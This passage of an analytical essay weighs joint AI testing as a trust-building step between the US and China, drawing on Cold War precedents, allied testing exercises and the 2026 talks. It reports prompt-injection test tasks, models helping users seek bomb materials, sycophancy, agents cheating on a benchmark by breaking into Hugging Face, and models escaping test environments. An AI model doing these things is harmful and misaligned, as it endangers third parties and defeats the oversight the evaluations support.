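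The experiment was also part of a broader change in Soviet policy. Hecker (2017), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, describes it as one of several steps Gorbachev took towards Reagan as economic and social problems mounted at home. A Soviet leader less interested in better relations would probably not have allowed it. So the experiment is better evidence that joint work can help a willing government finish an agreement than that it can persuade a reluctant one to seek it.

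The experiment's most lasting effect may have been on the scientists. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), Hecker traced the later cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories partly to the experiment and attributed much of its success to trust and personal friendship. Wade also thought the relationships mattered after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the heads of the two Russian weapons laboratories visited Livermore and Los Alamos for the first time, and about two weeks later American scientists went to Russia. A caption in CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* credits cooperation among Russia, the United States and Kazakhstan with helping contain the spread of nuclear materials in the 1990s.

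Most of this testimony comes from participants, who had reason to be proud of the work. The Soviet collapse also gave both governments an urgent new reason to guard Russia's nuclear materials, so they might have cooperated without the earlier friendships, though probably more slowly.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could do this because both countries would benefit if nobody set off a Soviet weapon by accident or without orders, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

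In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the complexity of a weapon's safety device affects whether a state can safely share the device. An engineer can explain the idea of a simple lock in a conversation. A more advanced system is built into the weapon, and helping a foreign laboratory with it takes prolonged contact between specialists, because much of the knowledge is practical and hard to write down. That contact could expose the weapon's design. Governments are therefore more likely to share complex systems when their scientists already have a working relationship, as American and Russian scientists did in the 1990s.

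Sharing the early locks required little trust and probably created little. The United States benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to misuse, whatever Moscow's intentions were. A hostile United States would have had the same reason to share, so although the Soviet Union learned something useful about locks, it learned little about American intentions.

RAND concludes from the case that a history of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, though its warning about advancing China's AI capabilities still applies. The isolated-network test, described in general terms, resembles an early lock because one side can explain it in a few pages. Teaching a rival's testers to bring out a model's best performance is closer to the advanced systems because it takes prolonged contact.

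### Apollo-Soyuz

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit. The crews shook hands on live television, visited each other's craft and worked together for two days.

The mission required serious engineering. The two spacecraft used different air at different pressures, so they needed a connecting module that worked as an airlock. Engineers from both countries also designed a new docking mechanism that let either craft take the active role. They visited each other's facilities, agreed on procedures and trained the crews together. Both governments spent heavily and risked a public failure.

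The Apollo-Soyuz docking succeeded in 1975, but relations then got worse. The superpowers backed opposing sides in Angola's civil war later that year, and in December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. No American spacecraft docked with a Russian one again until 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Engineers adapted the design of the 1975 docking mechanism for the later missions.

The mission did not cause the decline. Relations might have been even worse without it, though nothing in the sequence of events suggests a large effect either way. The successful docking showed that the two sides' engineers could rely on each other for two days in orbit, but it did not settle any question that divided their governments, and no agreement depended on the result. Neither side could infer much about the other's intentions from the expense, because a government planning to break its other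 promises could have spent the same money and enjoyed the same publicity.

### The nuclear laboratories of the United States and China

Scientific contact between the United States and China began as part of a political opening. After Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972, about five scientific delegations a year travelled in each direction until 1977, and the number of exchanges tripled in 1978. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) cites research that treats this contact as a catalyst for full diplomatic relations, which the two governments established in January 1979. Balancing the Soviet Union was also a strong motive for both governments.

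These visits brought weapons scientists together, sometimes without their knowing it. At a dinner in Washington in early 1979, the director of Los Alamos, Harold Agnew, talked to a Chinese physicist without realising that the man had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Agnew later left the laboratory, and as a private citizen he became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse, because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there transmitted seismic waves, which could help the United States measure Chinese explosions.

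In the mid-1990s the American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a formal programme on arms control and the protection of nuclear materials. Its main public result was a 1998 joint demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and tracking these materials. In 1999 a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the programme ended.

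Hecker rejects the belief that China's nuclear weapons programme succeeded mainly through imitation and "grand theft", and thinks cooperation helped make China a more responsible nuclear power. He points out that China tested its first fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before these exchanges began. He spent his career in the American laboratories, so he may be inclined to defend their contacts with Chinese scientists. But once Congress believed China was stealing secrets, visits by Chinese weapons scientists became hard to defend, even if no secrets had leaked through them.

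Official cooperation later resumed. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, the two countries opened a joint training and research centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject. Experts held unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026.

### A pledge and a telephone line

During Xi Jinping's state visit in 2015, the United States and China promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. They did not agree to stop spying for other purposes. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on the thief's intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

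Investigators may be able to trace stolen files to a computer in a particular country, but it is much harder to prove that officials there knew about the theft and meant it to benefit a company. No instrument can detect intent the way a seismometer detects a nuclear test. An AI agreement that banned "malicious" testing or "irresponsible" racing would be hard to verify for the same reason, while one that delayed a named model for three months would at least give inspectors something to look for.

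A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to use it. During the 2023 balloon incident, the Chinese military declined a call on the Defense Telephone Link, its existing crisis line with the U.S. military, even though the equipment worked. Kimmel fears that a hotline for AI incidents could fail in the same way if the incident were politically sensitive.

Neither the pledge nor the telephone line involved much joint technical work, so their failure is weak evidence about what testing can achieve. They are more useful as warnings that the agreements testing might support would also depend on terms that can be checked and on someone being willing to answer the phone.

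### When joint work mattered

Joint technical work may matter most when it settles a factual dispute that is blocking an agreement. The cases give this hypothesis limited support.

| Case | What the rivals shared | Dispute it could settle | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet moratorium, 1985–87 | A one-sided pause in testing | None | Washington kept testing and Moscow resumed |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Instruments and data near test sites | Whether stations inside the country could monitor tests | A larger network from 1988, but no change in White House policy |
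| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | On-site measurements of yield | Whether the 150-kiloton limit was verifiable | New protocols and ratification in 1990 |
| Weapon locks, early 1960s | Basic designs | None | No clear change in trust |
| Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | Docking equipment and procedures | None that blocked an agreement | Worse relations |
| US-China laboratory exchanges, 1990s | Methods for guarding nuclear materials | None that blocked an agreement | Collapse amid espionage charges |
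| Cyber pledge, 2015 | A promise | None, because intent was the issue | A short-lived agreement |
| Crisis telephone line, 2023 | A channel | None | An unanswered call |

The Joint Verification Experiment is the only clear success of this kind, and one success can't establish a rule. The most informative comparison is with the 12 stations that the White House refused in 1987, a year before it supported the experiment. Both addressed the same dispute. The stations would have provided evidence on every later Soviet test, while the experiment covered only two explosions. But the experiment used the administration's own method and led to a treaty it could accept, whereas the stations would have strengthened the case for a complete ban. The hypothesis therefore needs a further condition, that the government raising the technical objection is willing to sign an agreement once the objection is answered.

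Domestic politics in Washington and Moscow may explain more than the joint work does. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studies nine Soviet attempts to reassure Washington, none about nuclear testing, and judges that American officials misread four. He argues that officials believed signals when Soviet leaders risked their own political positions by acting against powerful groups at home, such as the military, and that the burden a signal placed on the state does not explain which ones they believed.

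Admitting American scientists to the area around the main test site probably offended parts of the Soviet military, so according to Bowen's theory it should have impressed the White House. The 1987 refusal doesn't fit the theory well, unless the White House opposed a test ban regardless of whether it thought the Soviets were sincere. If the theory is right, a Chinese offer to share AI tests might be more convincing if American officials could see that the military or a leading laboratory had opposed it.

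### The cases people remember

Advocates of AI cooperation tend to draw on the same few precedents. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, the weapon locks and the International Space Station. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites American and Soviet work on nuclear safety as proof that rivals can cooperate on strategic matters. That work does prove such cooperation is possible, but a list of successes cannot show how often it happens.

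Suppose rivals attempted 50 joint technical projects and 5 of them led to an agreement. If later writers described all 5 successes but only 5 of the 45 failures, half of the recorded projects would be successes, compared with one in ten of all projects. Adding well-known failures, such as the laboratory exchanges, corrects this only partly, because people remember those for the scandal, and projects that quietly came to nothing are still missing from the record.

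The successes are also closer to one piece of evidence than four, because the Kazakh stations, the IRIS network, the Joint Verification Experiment and the laboratory visits of 1992 all fall within six years and owe a great deal to Gorbachev's policies. A similar opening between Washington and Beijing cannot be taken for granted.

One forgotten failure began in 1979, when the two sides were negotiating a complete test ban. The American delegation proposed a US seismic station in Obninsk, Russia, without waiting for agreement on a wider network. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and the United States had tightened its controls on technology exports. Washington decided it could not supply the equipment.

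## What shared AI testing has produced among allies and competing companies

The Cold War cases involved real rivals but not AI. The shared tests of AI models since 2024 have been between friendly governments or companies based in the same country, so they are limited as evidence about rival powers. These tests do show what goes wrong when several teams test the same model, and how much each side is willing to publish.

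### One model, three sets of scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

Just before the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried testing a model together. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so nobody had to negotiate access. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams met weekly and ran public benchmarks, including a set of school maths problems and a reading test in which some questions had no answer. They knew these tests were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but they wanted to learn how to test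 together.

| Tester | Maths problems, % correct | Reading test, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after corrections | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths came from differences in how the three teams ran the test. They shared their code and the model's full outputs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the model's final answer in different ways. They had also set different limits on how long the model could reason. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

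The reading test scores differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. All three scores were reasonable measurements of the same model.

A difference of nine points could decide whether an agreement takes effect. If three governments had promised to pause any model that scored 75 or more on a test of a dangerous ability, and their results had differed as much as these did, the American and Singaporean testers would have reported that the model had reached the threshold, and the British testers that it had not. Allies would probably assume an honest difference in method, but rivals might suspect cheating, as Washington did when it misread Soviet explosions.

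The allies resolved the maths discrepancy by exchanging code and complete outputs. Rivals would be very reluctant to exchange these after a test of cyberattacks. The pilot also produced a suggestion to register the details of a test before running it, which rivals could adopt more easily. Two governments could agree on time limits, instructions and scoring rules without revealing how any model performed.

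### What the later exercises added

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and does not list the United States as a participant.

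The third exercise, in mid-2025, moved on to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participating governments and institutions, again without the United States. Singapore led a set of tests on fraud and leaks of private information. In one type of task, the agent had to read a file for a user that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data to somebody else. To pass, the agent had to ignore the instruction and still do the job.

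Each agent faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger model passed 46 per cent on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, models in ordinary conversation passed up to 99 per cent of some kinds of test. The two exercises used different models and tasks, and some of the agents' failures were technical, so the drop does not measure a loss of safety. But it suggests that two governments could exchange reassuring results about chatbots and learn little about how the same models behave as agents.

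The participants also had trouble agreeing on what counted as a pass. They had two AI models and several people grade the same answers. Depending on the language, one model gave a different grade from the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The human graders sometimes disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

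The automatic graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. If Washington and Beijing used the same grader for shared tests in English and Mandarin, one country's model could therefore look less safe than it was. Human graders who speak both languages could check for this, but the two governments would first have to agree on what safe behaviour is.

The exercises improved the testing. After the second one, the participants added a second automatic grader and hid the graders' verdicts from the people to avoid influencing them. During the third, they rewrote the graders' instructions, which had described only the ways an agent could fail.

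In the other half of the third exercise, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from public benchmarks. They began with identical settings and then changed one at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the success rate. More randomness in its answers lowered one model's success rate, but changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text the agents could read and write hardly helped. Results like these could help rivals avoid some arguments by showing which settings they most need to agree on. But the results may not hold for newer models, and the instructions had mattered a good deal in the pilot's reading test.

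Seah and colleagues identified the models only by letter and said test results were not the main focus. No developer had to answer for a bad score, and no government had to decide whether to delay a model. The exercises are good evidence that friendly institutes can align their methods, but they provide almost no evidence about what a government would do if a joint test found something alarming in a model it wanted to use.

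### The Network's narrower agenda

In late 2025 the Network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States remained a member, though it had not appeared in either list of participants since the pilot. The British-led hacking tests used software written by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI also hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. Even friendly governments compete over whose methods become the common standard. The following February, CAISI (2026) said that in the Network it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as sound measurement.

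The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first agreed guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) explains how to choose an existing benchmark, bring out a model's best performance, and record and debug a test. It covers automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, human uplift studies, and how to interpret results.

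Ten partners took 20 months from the pilot to agree on this guidance, and they started with some of the least sensitive material. The guidance is for organisations new to testing, which will probably start with automated benchmarks, and other documents already cover agents, so this choice doesn't show that the partners distrusted each other. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The same article describes a Canadian proposal that evaluators share as much as possible but withhold sensitive biological and cyber datasets. Rivals will need to withhold much more if partners need this exception.

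Smaller groups have gone further. Singapore AISI describes a joint test with South Korea in which agents attempted 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. The agents sometimes finished the job but mishandled private data. Two institutes can settle the details of such a test more easily than ten, which may be one advantage of talks limited to Washington and Beijing.

### American and British tests before release

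In late 2024 the American and British institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release. These tests were closer to the pre-release testing that Bessent discussed than the Network's exercises were, because the developers still had secrets to protect and could still have changed their plans.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments declare shared views or pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. They cite joint testing by the American and British institutes as an example of collaboration. Bessent's exchange of practices could be either, but only collaboration would let each side watch how the other tests.

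Still, the arrangement differed from an exchange between rivals in two ways. Both models belonged to American companies, so Britain did not have to expose a frontier model of its own in return. The two countries had also shared intelligence since the 1940s, and the trust between them made the tests possible. The tests could not have added much to that trust.

It is unclear whether the two institutes still test unreleased models together. Both remain in the Network, whose 2026 guidance draws heavily on an American draft standard.

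### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Competing companies have less reason than allies to be lenient with each other. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on the same day in August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already public, and each company reached the other's models through the service that paying developers use. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests, but gave no other special access. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic could not use tests that depended on reading the models' private reasoning. The companies exchanged results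 before publication to prevent serious misunderstandings.

Some of the findings were embarrassing. In simulated conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped users who wanted to buy nuclear materials, build improvised bombs or write spyware, often after a simple request. Anthropic found some sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) in every model except o3, including its own. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to end up encouraging users who seemed delusional. Overall, Anthropic judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better.

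OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more false claims. The Claude models were generally less resistant than OpenAI's reasoning models to prompts meant to bypass their safeguards, but they were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

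Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic used one of its own models to invent most of the test conversations and grade them, and it considered the absolute scores meaningless. OpenAI found that errors by its automatic grader had made the Claude models look worse on one test. After OpenAI allowed for those errors, the Claude models matched o3. Hostile governments could easily mistake such errors for bias. OpenAI found the errors itself and published the correction, which is some evidence of good faith.

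The exercise shows that competitors can publish unflattering results about each other and themselves without the arrangement collapsing. But neither company risked much. Anyone could already test these models, though not with the filters relaxed, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. A company that planned to race recklessly could have accepted the same terms, so the exercise is weak evidence of how either company would behave when safety required a costly delay.

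There is also little evidence that the results changed what the companies did. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and Anthropic said the exercise had taught it about its own models' limitations and improved its tools. These lessons were useful, but neither company had to hold back a model because of them.

OpenAI wrote that more standardisation would make future rounds easier. It is unclear whether the companies held a second round. In autumn 2026, they promised scrutiny by third parties.

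### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's answer

That promise followed a series of accidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the companies then offered to let embedded evaluators, outside experts working within the company, watch training, question staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

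Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September 2026 without waiting for an agreement with competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to do the same. This exchange looks like the first step in Osgood's strategy.

The resemblance to Osgood's initiatives is only partial. They were meant to convince an adversary that it had less to fear. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions, so its main audience was the public, not OpenAI. Altman's answer was also only a promise at first, and under Osgood's rules the next, larger step should depend on what the other side actually does.

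By December 2026 both companies had done something:

- **Anthropic** had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR was to publish its conclusions. Anthropic had also engaged the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio.
- **OpenAI** had signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its type, and Goodfire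 was to study the internal workings of models.

Critics said OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

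Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations and said that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements are fair, because OpenAI did reciprocate but took a smaller step than it had promised in September.

Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic was to pay Accenture directly for its evaluation. An evaluator with more business to lose may be slower to report bad news.

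Like visits by a rival's testers, embedded evaluators could still be a good signal, but only if they can look where the company would hide a dangerous result. Restricting their conversations with staff therefore greatly weakens the signal.

Political pressure also makes the pledges harder to interpret. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in late September, executives of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. After that, a careless company had almost as much reason as a careful one to invite evaluators in. How much access a company gives evaluators is now better evidence of how careful it is than whether it has them.

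### Why states would find this harder

Courts and regulators can punish companies that break promises to evaluators. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry. No court can make both the US and Chinese governments hand over their test records, and no regulator supervises them both.

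The press also helps expose disputes over access. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders learned of the disagreement within days, whereas an official who said the same about a secret government laboratory could go to prison.

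The companies' use of a shared intermediary might transfer better to rival governments. METR is to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can examine both competitors without either seeing the other's secrets. The governments would have to find an intermediary that both would admit and that had enough expertise to recognise a staged demonstration. Each would also worry that the other had recruited the intermediary's staff.

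Apollo's terms also let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential material from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI declines to vouch for the information, Apollo can disclose that.

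A similar rule between governments would let inspectors report which requests the host refused, even if they could not publish what they saw. A government that refused one request in a hundred would look different from one that refused every request about a particular data centre. Some refusals would only reflect ordinary fear of espionage, so inspectors would learn most from refusals the host could not explain that way.

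## What the United States and China have done about AI testing since 2024

There is no public evidence that the American and Chinese governments have exchanged AI test methods, test results or access to models. Since 2024 they have held at least two official meetings on AI, agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and announced several topics they intend to discuss. Bessent said he expected an exchange of testing practices, but Chinese officials do not appear to have publicly confirmed it.

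### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024 in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two sides' accounts of the meeting. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American limits on chip sales.

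The two governments had also sent different kinds of officials. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, with specialists in AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with technology ministries in a supporting role. Washington wanted to discuss the risks of AI, while Beijing seems to have treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks.

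This mismatch would be a serious problem for a testing exchange. Diplomats can pass on a question about how the other side gets a model to perform at its best, but they probably can't answer it or commit a laboratory to anything. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Geneva meeting stalled and want both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts in future.

Biden and Xi issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024, after the Geneva talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits those talks with producing the statement. MacCarthy and Schonander think each side had already settled its policy, which would give the talks a smaller role. The statement did not give either government a way to check on the other.

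Official talks on AI risk then stopped for about two years. After Donald Trump returned to office, the two governments negotiated mainly about chips and computing power.

### The agreement to talk again

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Bessent said the two delegations would set up a protocol for best practices to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. According to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026), he also said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing.

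Beijing made the formal announcement on 19 May, when Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. He did not say what it would cover. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had talked about a "race to the top" on safety and about checking the brakes before setting off, which suggests a wider agenda than Bessent's.

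Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. In July, Chinese officials were still trying to find out what was on the agenda, partly to decide whom to send.

Experts in both countries had already suggested testing as a subject. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) called for joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing. Xiao, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worried mainly that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A government that knew how the other side's models tend to fail might be less likely to make that mistake.

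Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also favoured exchanging evaluation methods and red-teaming practices, but only on equal terms. She said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

In Washington, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended that the two governments start with how to test models for extreme risks. It noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the results were similar to his company's.

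Two developers tested separately and reached similar conclusions, which is about as close as the two countries have come to a shared test result. Their results are a good sign that both developers take the risks seriously and can measure them. They provide little evidence of either government's intentions, because neither government had to agree to anything.

### Beijing's conditions and the offer of joint testing

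On 30 August 2026, three weeks before the talks began, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The account, Yuyuantantian, often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Its writers set two conditions for substantive talks:

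1. The participants must jointly draw a line between genuine security threats and "mere technological competition".
2. The United States must first prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies. In a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, the writers ask whether Washington should investigate those companies and have third parties audit them before it asks China to restrict models or disclose risks.

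The post also contained a proposal. For capabilities that "could genuinely cause serious harm", the writers suggested "joint testing and possible regulation".

Taken literally, this goes further than what Bessent described in November, because governments can share best practices by exchanging documents but can't test a model together that way. If Beijing agreed to joint tests of a leading Chinese model, American officials would learn a lot about China's AI and perhaps something about Beijing's intentions.

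But joint testing is sensitive enough that Beijing could expect Washington to refuse. So a government that did not want to open its laboratories could safely make the offer and look cooperative. The post also came from an affiliated account, not a ministry, so Chinese officials could drop the idea without breaking a promise.

American officials could have found out how serious the offer was by proposing a specific test. The Center for American Progress suggested that a working group explore what the Chinese proposal meant, but thought Washington should consult its allies before seriously considering any joint mechanism. It is not known whether American officials ever raised the offer with Beijing.

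The think tank also argued that the United States had mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Washington had restricted the release of some American models but had left alone Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Beijing could reasonably reply that it can't see how the American system works. The federal government reviews new models under an unpublished "voluntary framework", which campaigners have sued to make public. This secrecy makes Bessent's later statement harder to interpret. If American officials share their practices for testing models before release, they may have to either show Beijing material they have withheld from Americans or speak only in general terms.

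The first condition is harder to meet because the same ability can be a product and a threat. Anthropic's Mythos model is very good at finding security holes in software, which helps companies repair them and helps attackers break in. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared someone might use Mythos against their country and wanted to know why Anthropic wouldn't let China use it for normal purposes. American officials could have called this skill a competitive advantage or a security risk, depending on the meeting.

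### The September talks and the incident channel

On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and China called the accusation "groundless". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes these events.

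The talks went ahead in New York on 20 September. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, and told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security.

The Chinese account was much shorter. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua published by China Daily, was almost entirely about trade, although the newspaper put AI in the headline. The report's last sentence said that the two teams had also "held dialogues on AI-related issues", but gave no details of what they had discussed.

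The delegations were more evenly matched than in Geneva. Bessent and He were both senior enough to make commitments, and each led his country's side of the trade talks. But this arrangement makes it easier for either government to use AI safety as leverage in talks over tariffs or semiconductors. AI testing is also not the main job of either man, so an exchange of methods would still depend on which experts they brought in.

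Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the dialogue would cover the "risks and benefits" of AI. The White House described the dialogue in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. It said the two leaders had agreed to use that wording, but the foreign ministry kept using the term AI.

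The difference in names probably matters little by itself, but it shows how two governments can leave the same meeting with different accounts of what they agreed. Unofficial talks have run into the same difficulty, and Tsinghua CISS reports that its long-running dialogue with American experts has produced three research reports on AI terminology. Testers would need to define their terms at least as carefully, because two governments that mean different things by "loss of control" could run the same test and disagree about whether a model had failed.

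Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress had listed five things they might achieve, which makes a useful yardstick.

| What the think tank proposed | What the governments announced in September |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | A channel for AI incidents, with few details |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | Nothing reported |
| A working group on how each side uses testing and restrictions to slow AI development, with a date to meet | A dialogue on risks and benefits, to resume in November |
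| A joint declaration that the latest research on controlling AI should be public | Nothing reported |
| A joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control | Separate accounts of the summit |

The governments fully achieved at most one of these, and the incident channel still lacked basic details. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash could all qualify. China and the United States have often failed to reach each other through earlier crisis lines, so agreeing to have another is a modest achievement.

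The channel is still relevant to testing. Suppose an American company discovered during a test that its agents had broken into a Chinese computer. If Washington reported this through the channel before Beijing found out, it would be admitting a fault it might have been able to hide. That would be better evidence of good faith than a testing protocol, at least if the report was complete. Neither government is known to have used the channel this way.

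### Bessent's statement and the Shenzhen meeting

In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, Bessent said the United States and China "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

His wording was fairly cautious. "Best practices" are methods, not test results or access to models, and "expect" means the exchange had not happened yet. The published excerpts of the speech do not name a participating agency, a date, or any model that either side would test.

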